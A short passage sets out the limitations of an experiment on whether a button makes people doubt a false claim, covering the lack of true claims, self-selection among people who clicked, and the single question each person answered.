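Because everyone received a false claim, the experiment can't show whether the button would have made people doubt true claims too. People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, although that would not explain a fall in trust among those who had to click. Each person asked only one question, so it is unclear whether people would keep clicking the button in daily use.
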